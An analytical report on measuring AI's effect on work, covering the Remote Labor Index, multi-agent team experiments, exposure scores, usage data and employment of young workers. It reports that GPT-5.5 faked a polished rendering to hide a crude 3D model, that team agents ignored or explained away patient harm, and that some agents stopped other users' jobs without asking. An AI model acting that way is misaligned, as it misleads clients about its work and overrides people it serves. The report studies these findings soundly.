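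By July 2026, the top score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Import AI (2026) give 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Some of the rise since launch comes from a better set-up. Agents now have a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticises each result as a demanding client would, until it is satisfied or the budget runs out. This helps because agents tend to overrate their own work. The model still matters a great deal, as Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of set-up, though on a bigger budget. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

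It is less clear whether a 16% success rate is worth paying for. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. If a client tries Fable 5 first and hires the professional whenever it fails, the client saves 15.8% of $600 in professional fees, about $95 per project, assuming the success rate is the same for cheap and expensive projects. To save money overall, the AI run and the client's checking must together cost less than that. The benchmark allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. A client who can use a half-good result as a starting point would save more.

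Checking is the harder part to automate. The researchers built an AI judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's, and they tuned it to match human verdicts on four older systems. On two newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

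In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but it can't measure how much work AI can do. A firm that used such a judge to accept or reject projects would pay for a lot of bad work.

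### Feedback that comes late

Human judges on the Remote Labor Index decide whether the tree-care advertisement looks professional. They don't find out whether it brings in customers, which is what the company cares about and might learn only after a season. A marketing manager has to act on evidence that comes late and is hard to separate from the effects of the weather and the competition, and may have to drop a plan that everyone liked.

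Such work is hard to test because its outcomes can take months to appear. If they take six months, a benchmark takes six months to run, however many copies of the agent work in parallel. At a doubling time of four months, the best models' time horizon would grow almost threefold in that period, and the result would describe a model that few people still use. Simulations can run faster, but somebody has to program how the customers behave, and an agent that does well may only have learned how the simulation works.

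The claim that AI handles late feedback badly rests mostly on the argument that companies can't easily train for it. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how far AI lags behind people. People also learn slowly from feedback that is late and noisy, and may do no better than an AI that has read about thousands of similar campaigns.

The evidence on tacit knowledge, meaning what people know about their work but can't fully put into words, is similarly limited. Lund and colleagues argue that a task list can't capture the "connective tissue between items". They cite disagreement among AI raters, but this shows only that ratings of such work are unreliable, not that AI would do it badly. METR's comparison of contractors with the people who maintained its code is better evidence that knowledge picked up on the job is very useful, but it can't show how much of that knowledge an agent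 could get from old messages and notes.

### Agents in teams

Coordination is easier to measure than late feedback, because researchers can give the same work to one agent and to several and compare the results. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), AI agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 synthetic patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a patient with untreated sepsis dies. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. That budget pays for treating at most 14 of the 100 patients, so no program can do both, and the experiment is about which goal the agents put first.

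In one version, a single agent built the whole program. In the other, a manager agent split the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coding agents, which could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did, a difference of 16 to 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

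The researchers trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents assigned a single module often didn't run the finished program on patient data, so they didn't see which patients it missed. Agents that did see harm were more likely than a lone agent to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's problem. Keeping to an assigned module is sensible in itself, since agents shouldn't rewrite their colleagues' work uninvited.

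Having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, did not close the gap, and a group chat closed it only partly. The gap closed reliably when the manager both wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work and made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any module. Part of the improvement came from the written requirements making the agents more cautious in general, rather than from better coordination.

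The 59-point loss shouldn't be taken as normal for teams, because the researchers chose two software tasks where earlier work had already found a gap. The size of the gap also varied with no clear trend across their tests, which include a news recommender and ten consulting proposals. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another. The tests do show that a single agent's results don't predict how a team of the same agents will behave. METR's horizons come from agents that attempt each task as a unit, so they aren't a reliable guide for a firm that splits a long job among many agents.

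In that experiment, the agents shared a goal. In many workplaces, each person will have their own agent, and the agents will compete for the same meeting rooms, budgets and appointments. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built four such settings in *Worse Together* and compared a single agent serving every user with a team of agents, one for each user. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome. In the clinic setting, this is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the routine patient they displaced got a new one.

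| What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with messaging | Best fix for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget too small for all their jobs | 64% | 30% | Beats the single agent with 4 or 8 users, once a lead agent ranks jobs by value |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97%, once agents know the release manager's priorities and the lead drops the last item |
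| A fully booked clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95%, with stricter booking instructions |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged shared meals and lodging, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

Teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing as teams grew. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher because at least one agent was setting priorities, but researchers would object to having their running jobs stopped.

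The clinic results suggest that coordination requires more than shared information. In half of the scenarios, the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls that different agents took. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5's team failed to book in those scenarios, some agent had all the facts by the end but didn't act on them. Opus 5 agents mostly offered these patients a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. Opus 5 did better, at 81%, in teams without direct messaging, though these agents could still read shared patient notes. A clear rule that urgent patients must get a visit the same day fixed the booking problem, while more communication did not.

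### Work that passes between people and agents

Tests of agents alone leave out the person who will usually be part of the project. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), came closer to that arrangement. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, working with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

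Better AI can make a person and an agent faster together, but that comparison doesn't separate the person's contribution from the model's. The goal was also a single number, the running time, so nobody had to decide what the project was for. The Taobao experiment, where staff took over chats that the AI couldn't finish, is closer to an ordinary handover, but customer chats are short. Answering Kwa's question, whether an AI with a very long horizon could do a long project with normal feedback from a manager, requires a study in which work goes back and forth for weeks and the plan changes along the way.

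### Whether these are tasks after all

A defender of task-based scores can reply that judgement and coordination are tasks too, but poorly described ones. O*NET's general work activities include "Coordinating the Work and Activities of Others", and its task list for customer service representatives includes referring unresolved grievances to another department. Raters labelled such items like any others. If the labels are bad, the defender can argue for better descriptions and tests.

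The team experiments support this reply surprisingly well. In the clinic and merge-queue scenarios, agents did well once somebody had written the missing demand down as an instruction or a priority order. They had failed earlier because the brief left it out, and "book urgent patients today, even if a routine patient has to move" is a good task statement. However, the researchers had built the scenarios and knew the right priorities. In a real clinic, noticing that the rule is missing is part of the manager's job. That work is closer to METR's evaluation-design task, where models are only now reaching the required standard. In the sepsis experiment, a better task statement would not have been enough, because the agent in charge of safety needed authority over other agents' modules.

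Coordination also depends on how a firm divides the work, which is a harder problem for the defence. If one agent takes every call at the clinic, it has no colleagues to message. An exposure score for a scheduler treats "confer with colleagues about urgent cases" as a fixed task that AI either can or can't speed up. But AI could do that task badly and still make it unnecessary, by doing the work that used to take five people who had to confer. AI can also add coordination work. If each of the sixteen researchers who share a computing budget gets a personal agent, someone has to set priorities among the sixteen agents, a task that wasn't on anyone's list before.

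## Exposure scores and the actual use of AI at work

If exposure scores work as intended, people should use AI most on the tasks that raters expected it to speed up. Researchers have checked this by classifying what people type into chatbots and by surveying workers. The two methods can give very different results, even for a single occupation such as customer service.

### Scores built from conversations

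Anthropic uses software to match samples of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used these matches to calculate a score called observed exposure. A task counts if, according to the 2023 ratings, an LLM could halve the time it takes, and if enough work-related conversations involve it. It gets full weight when Claude does it with little human involvement and half weight when a person works on it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

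Suppose a clerk spends 30% of the day on invoices that firms now process automatically with Claude, 40% on letters that people draft with Claude, and 30% on phone calls. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 50%.

The scores are well below the 2023 ratings of what LLMs could do. According to those ratings, LLMs could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covers only 33%. Computer programmers rank highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero. Authorising drug refills was rated fully exposed in 2023, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it.

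Microsoft's version comes from Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*. They took 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, and had GPT-4o label each one with O*NET's work activities, using a level of the database that has 332 categories. It labelled the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If somebody asks how to clear a printer jam, the goal is to operate office equipment and the action is to give instructions. In 40% of conversations, the goals and actions had no activity in common. Each activity then adds to an occupation's applicability score:

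contribution = weight × completion rate × scope

Each activity adds the product of its weight, completion rate and scope to an occupation's score. The weight is the activity's importance to the occupation, the completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI finished the task, and the scope is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity with a weight of 0.4, a completion rate of 80% and a scope of 50% adds 0.16. Activities that make up less than 0.05% of use add nothing. The final score is the average of the scores for goals and actions. Media and communication workers average 0.38, while home health aides and nursing assistants average 0.04.

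Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% threshold so that few occupations would have all or none of their activities counted. The scores are therefore useful for ranking occupations, but their absolute size means little. The threshold also hides how common AI use is, because an activity just above it counts the same as one far above it. In addition, the logs come from a free chatbot that people use at home as well as at work. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *AI in the Enterprise* by classifying about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's office chatbot, which people use almost entirely for work. They too found broad but uneven use, with a shift from looking things up towards writing and communicating.

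### What workers report

Chat logs cover only people who use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a survey designed to represent US adults aged 18 to 64. Nearly 14,000 workers answered in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker named an occupation, saw its ten most important O*NET work activities, and ticked the ones they do, then the ones they regularly use generative AI for. The results are the first national figures on the share of workers who use AI for each task.

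By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024. The researchers describe this use as "widespread but shallow". At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but more than half use it in only about 40%. The share of people doing a task who use AI for it exceeds half in fewer than 3% of tasks. The highest share is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nearly all workers in high-use occupations use AI, but for different parts of the job.

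Bick and colleagues then checked how much of the variation in use each exposure score explains. For the Eloundou scores, they used the versions labelled by GPT-4.

| Exposure score | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, direct | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, half-credit | 40% | 34% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, full-credit | 50% | 44% |
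| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 53% | not scored |
| Webb | 23% | not scored |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 0.6% | not scored |

The best scores explain about half of the variation in AI use between occupations. Sampling noise probably explains only a little of the rest, since occupations' rates in one round of the survey correlate at about 0.8 with their rates in the others, and the researchers pooled all four rounds.

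The direct score, which counts only what a 2023 chatbot could do alone, barely predicts actual use. One reason is that chatbots have since gained abilities, such as searching the web and reading long files, that raters in 2023 assigned to future software. Another is that GPT-4 and human raters hardly agreed on which tasks belonged in the direct category. The score that gave full credit for software not yet built in 2023 best predicted use in 2025 and 2026, but that doesn't settle how much credit to give software that is still unbuilt today.

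Exposure scores do much worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI. A worker's exact occupation explains about 18% of the variation between workers, and the best exposure scores explain 8% to 9%. The task explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for a particular task. The task and the worker together explain 44%, because some people use AI for most of what they do and others for almost nothing. Age, education, race and sex explain very little of the difference between people.

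Bick and colleagues think that learning partly explains how many tasks workers use AI for. The average worker does 4.7 tasks, and AI users who had already been using it six months earlier used it on 0.4 more tasks than newer users. Keen people start early, so this comparison is weak evidence of learning. To address this, they compared workers in the same broad occupational group whose other tasks differ in how commonly people use AI for them. When a worker's use of AI on other tasks was 10 percentage points higher for this reason, the chance of using it on the task in question was about 5 points higher. Attributing this to learning assumes that, within those groups, keen AI users don't choose jobs with more AI-friendly tasks, which is doubtful. If learning does matter, AI use will spread to more tasks even without better models, and no exposure score includes that effect.

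### Why the chat logs and the survey disagree

Bick and colleagues also calculated each of O*NET's 332 activities' share of AI use in the survey and in logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The survey's shares correlate at 0.11 with OpenAI's, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. The companies' shares correlate with one another little better, at 0.08 to 0.38.

Some disagreement is inevitable, because a task's share of conversations is not its adoption rate:

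conversations about a task = workers who do it × share who use AI for it × conversations per user

Suppose 10% of workers write reports, and 20% of them use AI for it and have one conversation each. Another 2% of workers fix code, and 60% of them use AI for it and have ten conversations each. Fixing code then accounts for six times as many conversations as writing reports, although fewer people use AI for it.

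The bigger problem is how software assigns conversations to tasks. An O*NET task often combines an activity with its purpose in a particular occupation. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to help analyse data for a paper, the matching O*NET activity for professors is "Research topics in area of expertise". The software is given the conversation but usually not the user's job, so it may choose "Analyze data to identify trends", which O*NET does not list for professors. Conversations from every occupation therefore get assigned to generic activities. In OpenAI's logs, 15% of use is classified as editing written materials, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. The ten largest activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the companies' logs and 22% in the survey.

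This matters for occupation scores because a lawyer's editing may be counted in the total for editors. Anthropic's survey of its users, published in June, contains a similar mismatch. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic explains that managers use Claude for things other than managing.

The survey of workers has the opposite bias. It offers each person ten tasks from the official list, so a lawyer who edits with AI has to report that under another task or leave it out. Its figure for editing, 0.1% of AI use, is bound to be too low. The survey also misses AI that people don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions. When the researchers grouped the activities into 37 broader categories, the survey's correlation with OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs rose to 0.54. This means that much of the disagreement comes from how activities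 are labeled. The correlation with Microsoft's logs reached only 0.21, which may reflect a different set of users.

### Between feasible and used

In Bick and colleagues' model, a worker uses AI for a task if the productivity gain exceeds the cost of using it, and that cost varies by task and worker. To see where the cost might be high, they predicted each occupation's AI use from its full-credit exposure score and looked for the largest prediction errors.

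| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical workers use AI much less than predicted, and people who decide for themselves how to work tend to use it more. Some of the gaps between predicted and actual use are probably noise. Occupations with as few as 20 respondents were included, and in a sample that small, a true rate of 50% could be measured as anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The surprising figure for construction equipment operators may be an example. The low figures for clerical jobs are more convincing because they appear in several similar occupations.

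Deployment costs are one likely reason that the use of AI at work doesn't match exposure scores. A medical secretary's AI is of limited use until it is connected to the clinic's records, and connecting it costs about the same for three secretaries as for a hundred. Suppose the connection costs $20,000 and saves each secretary half an hour a day, over 230 working days a year, at $20 an hour. A clinic with three secretaries saves $6,900 a year and needs almost three years to recover the cost, while a hospital with a hundred saves $230,000 a year and recovers it in about a month, even though the exposure score is the same in both workplaces.

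Regulation and liability probably matter too. Only 5% of workers who prescribe medical treatments or devices use AI to do so, compared with a predicted 26%. The 2023 rubric listed prescribing as an example of an exposed task. Privacy rules can also keep confidential records out of a chatbot. Bick and colleagues offer these as plausible explanations, but they didn't ask respondents why they avoid AI.

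Sometimes the worker is better placed than AI to do the task. Suppose that asking AI for a letter and checking the draft takes six minutes. A clerk who needs fifteen minutes to write one gains from using AI, but a clerk who needs five loses, as the most skilled agents did in one of the Alibaba experiments. A rater who imagines an average worker gives the task the same label for both clerks. Bick and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Ilse Lindenlaub and co-authors that models this comparative advantage. In the model, an exposed occupation uses little AI if its workers are still more productive than the AI or if the AI is expensive to use. The study also found, using a representative 2024 survey of German workers, that exposure predicts adoption only moderately well.

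Workers also differ in what they want AI to do. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations how much they wanted AI to do each of their tasks entirely, and asked 52 AI experts how well it could. The workers leaned towards automation for 46% of the 844 tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. The correlation between what workers wanted and what experts thought possible was only 0.17. Workers were less willing to hand over a task if they enjoyed it or feared losing their jobs as a result. In arts, design and media, they wanted automation for just 17% of tasks.

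The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in early 2025. Shao and colleagues treat this as a sign of unmet demand, but that is hard to judge without knowing how many people work in those occupations. Preferences may matter most where workers choose their own tools. *From Tool to Agent* observes that studies of preferences measure what workers want, while an employer that has already deployed a system decides how much authority to give it. A customer service representative who dislikes AI can ignore a chatbot in a browser but can't stop the company from using one to answer customers.

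### What observed use is evidence of

Chat logs and surveys are good evidence that people use AI for a kind of work, but much weaker evidence that AI replaces the people who do it. In Anthropic's sample from November 2025, 52% of Claude conversations were augmentation and 45% were automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Even "automation" here often means that a worker gave Claude an instruction and took the result, so an employer still pays somebody for the task. Replacement is more likely in Anthropic's API traffic, where most use is automated.

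Anthropic's half weight for augmentation doesn't solve this. An occupation in which people use Claude as an assistant for 60% of their time scores 30%, the same as one in which Claude does 30% of the work alone. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against assuming from their own scores that jobs will disappear wherever AI performs the activity itself. They cite cash machines, which took over a central task of bank tellers. The number of tellers still grew, because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them.

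Anthropic's observed exposure measure also isn't an independent test of the 2023 ratings, because it includes them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) therefore classes it as a hybrid measure. This means some of the agreement that Mouchel and colleagues found between their evidence-based scores and observed exposure was built in. The improvement they reported is still informative, because adding evidence raised their scores' match with observed exposure while slightly lowering the match with the 2023 ratings.

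Raw usage data give a fairer test of exposure scores. Anthropic found that 97% of Claude use fell on tasks that the 2023 ratings marked as exposed, so people seldom use it for work that raters considered not exposed. This figure doesn't account for the many exposed tasks with little or no use. Microsoft's applicability scores, which don't include the 2023 ratings, correlate with them at 0.73 across occupations. The ratings therefore explain about 53% of the variation in Microsoft's scores, close to the best result in the survey by Bick and colleagues.

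Comparisons between countries are a weaker test of exposure scores, though their results look more impressive. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) averaged occupations' exposure across the workforce of each of 141 countries and found that countries scoring 0.10 higher had about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. But exposure in this data closely follows national income and the share of white-collar jobs. Rich countries would probably use more AI even if the scores were wrong about which office jobs AI suits.

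Anthropic's estimate that more than 70% of customer service representatives' tasks are exposed and the survey's finding that 30% of these workers use AI can both be right. Businesses increasingly send customer inquiries to Claude through the API, where it can answer without a representative, while the survey covers only people who still have the job. If a company's chatbot took over every routine inquiry, observed exposure could rise while the survey's figure stayed the same, because the remaining representatives might not use AI themselves. The logs don't show how many people used to answer those inquiries or what happened to those workers.

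## Exposure scores and changes in employment and pay

Usage data can't show whether anyone has lost a job to AI, but payroll, survey and unemployment records might. Researchers can compare these records with exposure scores to check whether exposed occupations do worse than others, and by how much. The scores have a fair record of predicting which occupations do worse, but a poor record of predicting the size of the difference.

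### The 47% forecast

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) retraced how they reached this figure. At an Oxford workshop in early 2013, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers marked 37 of 70 sample occupations as fully automatable. Frey and Osborne's model then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of full automation, and they counted all jobs in occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 as high risk.

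That cut-off is arbitrary, and the headline share of jobs depends on it. Coelli and Borland get 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with 0.9. The answers from the workshop are a more serious weakness. Participants marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their O*NET entry includes interpreting records to give advice. The model also gave higher probabilities to jobs that need more manual dexterity, even though Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as one of the abilities that machines lacked.

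Coelli and Borland then compared the probabilities with US employment in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The full range of probabilities predicted growth slightly better. Employment in an occupation with an automation probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than in one with a probability of 0. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

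Most of this predictive information was already available from the 2003 task model. Coelli and Borland followed that model and sorted occupations by whether their work is routine and whether it is mental or manual. Employment in routine mental jobs, in offices and sales, grew by about 1%, while employment in the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%. Within these groups, the gap in growth linked to Frey and Osborne's probabilities shrank to 2.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

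Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs firms could automate, not how many they would. Coelli and Borland accept this, so they test the ranking of occupations rather than the 47% estimate. But Frey and Osborne also wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Personal care aides were one of those occupations, and their number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in the five years of the test.

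In 2022, Michael Handel, a sociologist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, ran a similar check on occupations used as examples in well-known writing on automation. Eleven of them grew by 13.9% on average between 2008 and 2018, according to *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Handel found no general acceleration in job losses and no break with the trends from before the new AI. He points out that a growing population buys more of most things, that cheaper services attract more customers, and that firms give people new tasks when machines take over the old ones. Some estimates of the jobs at risk from self-driving trucks also start from the wrong number, a category of three million drivers and sales workers. Only 1.7 million of them drive heavy trucks, and some of those drive cement mixers.

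An occupation can grow while some of the work within it declines. Employment of interpreters and translators grew 49.4%, one of the largest gains in Handel's group. But according to Epoch AI, Yilmaz and colleagues studied online translators and found that after Google introduced its AI translation system in 2016 and 2017, the value of work in the affected language pairs fell by about 30% relative to other pairs. The loss was mostly in routine translation, and creative adaptation showed no decline. Neither a single exposure score for all translators nor a national headcount can separate the two kinds of work.

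### Unemployment claims before ChatGPT

Employment totals miss another kind of harm, because an occupation can grow while some of its workers lose their jobs. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used records of unemployment benefits from 2010 to 2020. For each occupation group, state and month, they calculated

unemployment risk = people claiming benefits ÷ (people claiming benefits + people employed)

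They compared this risk with a dozen scores, including Frey and Osborne's, Webb's, the 2023 LLM ratings and some older measures of computer use and routine work. The scores barely agreed with one another. One score typically explained about 7% of the variation in another, and some pairs were negatively correlated. No single score predicted unemployment risk well. Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 0.1% of its variation, and the best score, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7%.

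A model that combined the scores, with a fitted weight for each, explained 29.8% of the variation, much more than any single score did. Education, skills, state, season and year together explained 57.4%, and adding the exposure scores raised this to 75.5%. Frank, Ahn and Moro conclude that technology contributes to unemployment, though they say that their method can't establish cause.

The gain may come from the scores identifying workers' occupation groups. The claims data sort workers into only 22 broad groups, and a dozen scores together come close to identifying which group a worker belongs to. Construction workers claim benefits more often than office workers, and their claims are seasonal, so a model that can identify construction workers will predict unemployment well whatever its inputs were meant to measure. Testing the model on held-out records doesn't rule this out if those records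 come from the same 22 groups. The weight on the LLM score was negative, so groups more exposed to language models had less unemployment, other things equal. Chatbots can't have caused this, because the data end two years before ChatGPT's release.

Firms' own hiring gives somewhat better evidence for the same period. Epoch AI reports that Acemoglu and colleagues (2020) found in job advertisements that companies whose work was exposed to AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer of the exposed jobs. The result held with Webb's scores and those of Felten and colleagues, and less firmly with those of Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock. Studies of the AI scores found no matching fall in hiring across the whole economy. Before 2022, the scores seem to have reflected changes inside adopting firms that were too small or too scattered to show up in national figures.

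### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known test of the generative-AI period uses records from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) sorted occupations into fifths by their half-credit score from the 2023 ratings and followed employment by age until September 2025. After allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, they found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, but no such fall among experienced workers.

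In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and reported 19%. The two figures are not comparable, because the new one drops the adjustment for firms. It is simple enough to check by hand. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grown about 10% in the other three:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

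By this method the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months.

For the workforce as a whole, the same scores predict very little. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% over the period, compared with 6% for all workers in the sample. Young workers are less than a tenth of the total, so a large gap among them barely affects the average. The 2023 scores would have roughly predicted where graduates would struggle, but a forecast of overall job losses by 2026 based on them would have been wrong.

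The kind of AI use also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to estimate how much of Claude's use in each occupation automates work and how much augments it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automation was associated with about 10% lower employment, while augmentation showed no clear link. The link with automation weakened with age, and among people in their forties, more augmentation was associated with about 2% higher employment. The researchers call this their most direct evidence on how AI affects jobs, but it depends on Anthropic's loose definition of automation.

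The researchers present it as a strength that their results also hold for five other exposure scores. Whichever score they used, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%. But one of the five, by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, explained less than 1% of the differences in AI use between occupations in the survey by Bick and colleagues. If a score that barely predicts who uses AI is associated with the same fall in employment, some of that fall may come from another feature that high-scoring occupations share.

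### Rival explanations

In benefit records up to October 2025, people in occupation groups highly exposed to AI usually have a much lower risk of unemployment than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and Frank and colleagues (the 2026 study of jobs before ChatGPT) argue that the rate increases fit the timing better than ChatGPT does. The shrinkage tracks the interest rate. When the model includes the rate, the period since ChatGPT adds practically nothing to the explanation. Without the rate, the same model shows a large and highly significant effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release.

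Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the payroll data to test several rival explanations. The table gives the change in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. Changes are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Adjusting for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
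|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that interest rates make almost no difference, which appears to directly contradict Frank and colleagues. Part of the conflict comes from how each team measures the effect of rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use estimates of how each occupation responded to rate changes before 2020. They concede that these mostly capture goods-producing industries, so the estimates could miss harm to office jobs from higher rates. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

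The two teams also count different people. Benefit records cover people who had a job and lost it, and new graduates who can't find work often can't claim. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, the effect would appear in payroll data but not in benefit claims. To include new graduates, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. That gap opened before ChatGPT, so some of the trouble for young workers predates it even when measured by hiring.

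Over-hiring during the pandemic is the other main possible explanation. Employment in exposed jobs did boom in 2020, when office staff could work from home. For workers aged 22 to 25, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and by November 2022 the gap between the two groups was about what it had been in 2018 and 2019. The remaining 17 points came afterwards, whereas a correction for over-hiring should have stopped at the old level. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also changes the estimate very little, so the decline isn't just due to software companies hiring too many people.

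Adjusting for education weakens the AI explanation the most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimate in one sample and cuts it by more than two thirds in the other, where the true effect could easily be zero. Perhaps something else, such as disrupted schooling, hurt graduates' job prospects in these years, and the exposure score only identified the jobs that graduates do. Or perhaps AI replaces the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Payroll data can't show which is right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a range of 9 to 18 points, and they describe their findings as facts about employment, not as estimates of what AI caused.

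### The same ranking with a different size

Even the unadjusted gap may be much smaller nationally. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and the sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the sample with the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, for 2022 to 2024.

| Young workers, most exposed fifth against least exposed fifth | Payroll sample | ACS | 95% interval, ACS |
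|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points | +10.4 to +38.6 |

The payroll data and the survey agree almost exactly in white-collar business but point in opposite directions in schools, hospitals and government. The survey is also imperfect because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered respondents' weights in 2024. Without weights, the overall gap widens from −2.2 to −4.7 points, still much smaller than the payroll figure. Young people whom large firms no longer hire may be finding similar jobs at smaller or newer firms outside ADP's sample, in which case job losses at ADP's clients would overstate the losses to young workers.

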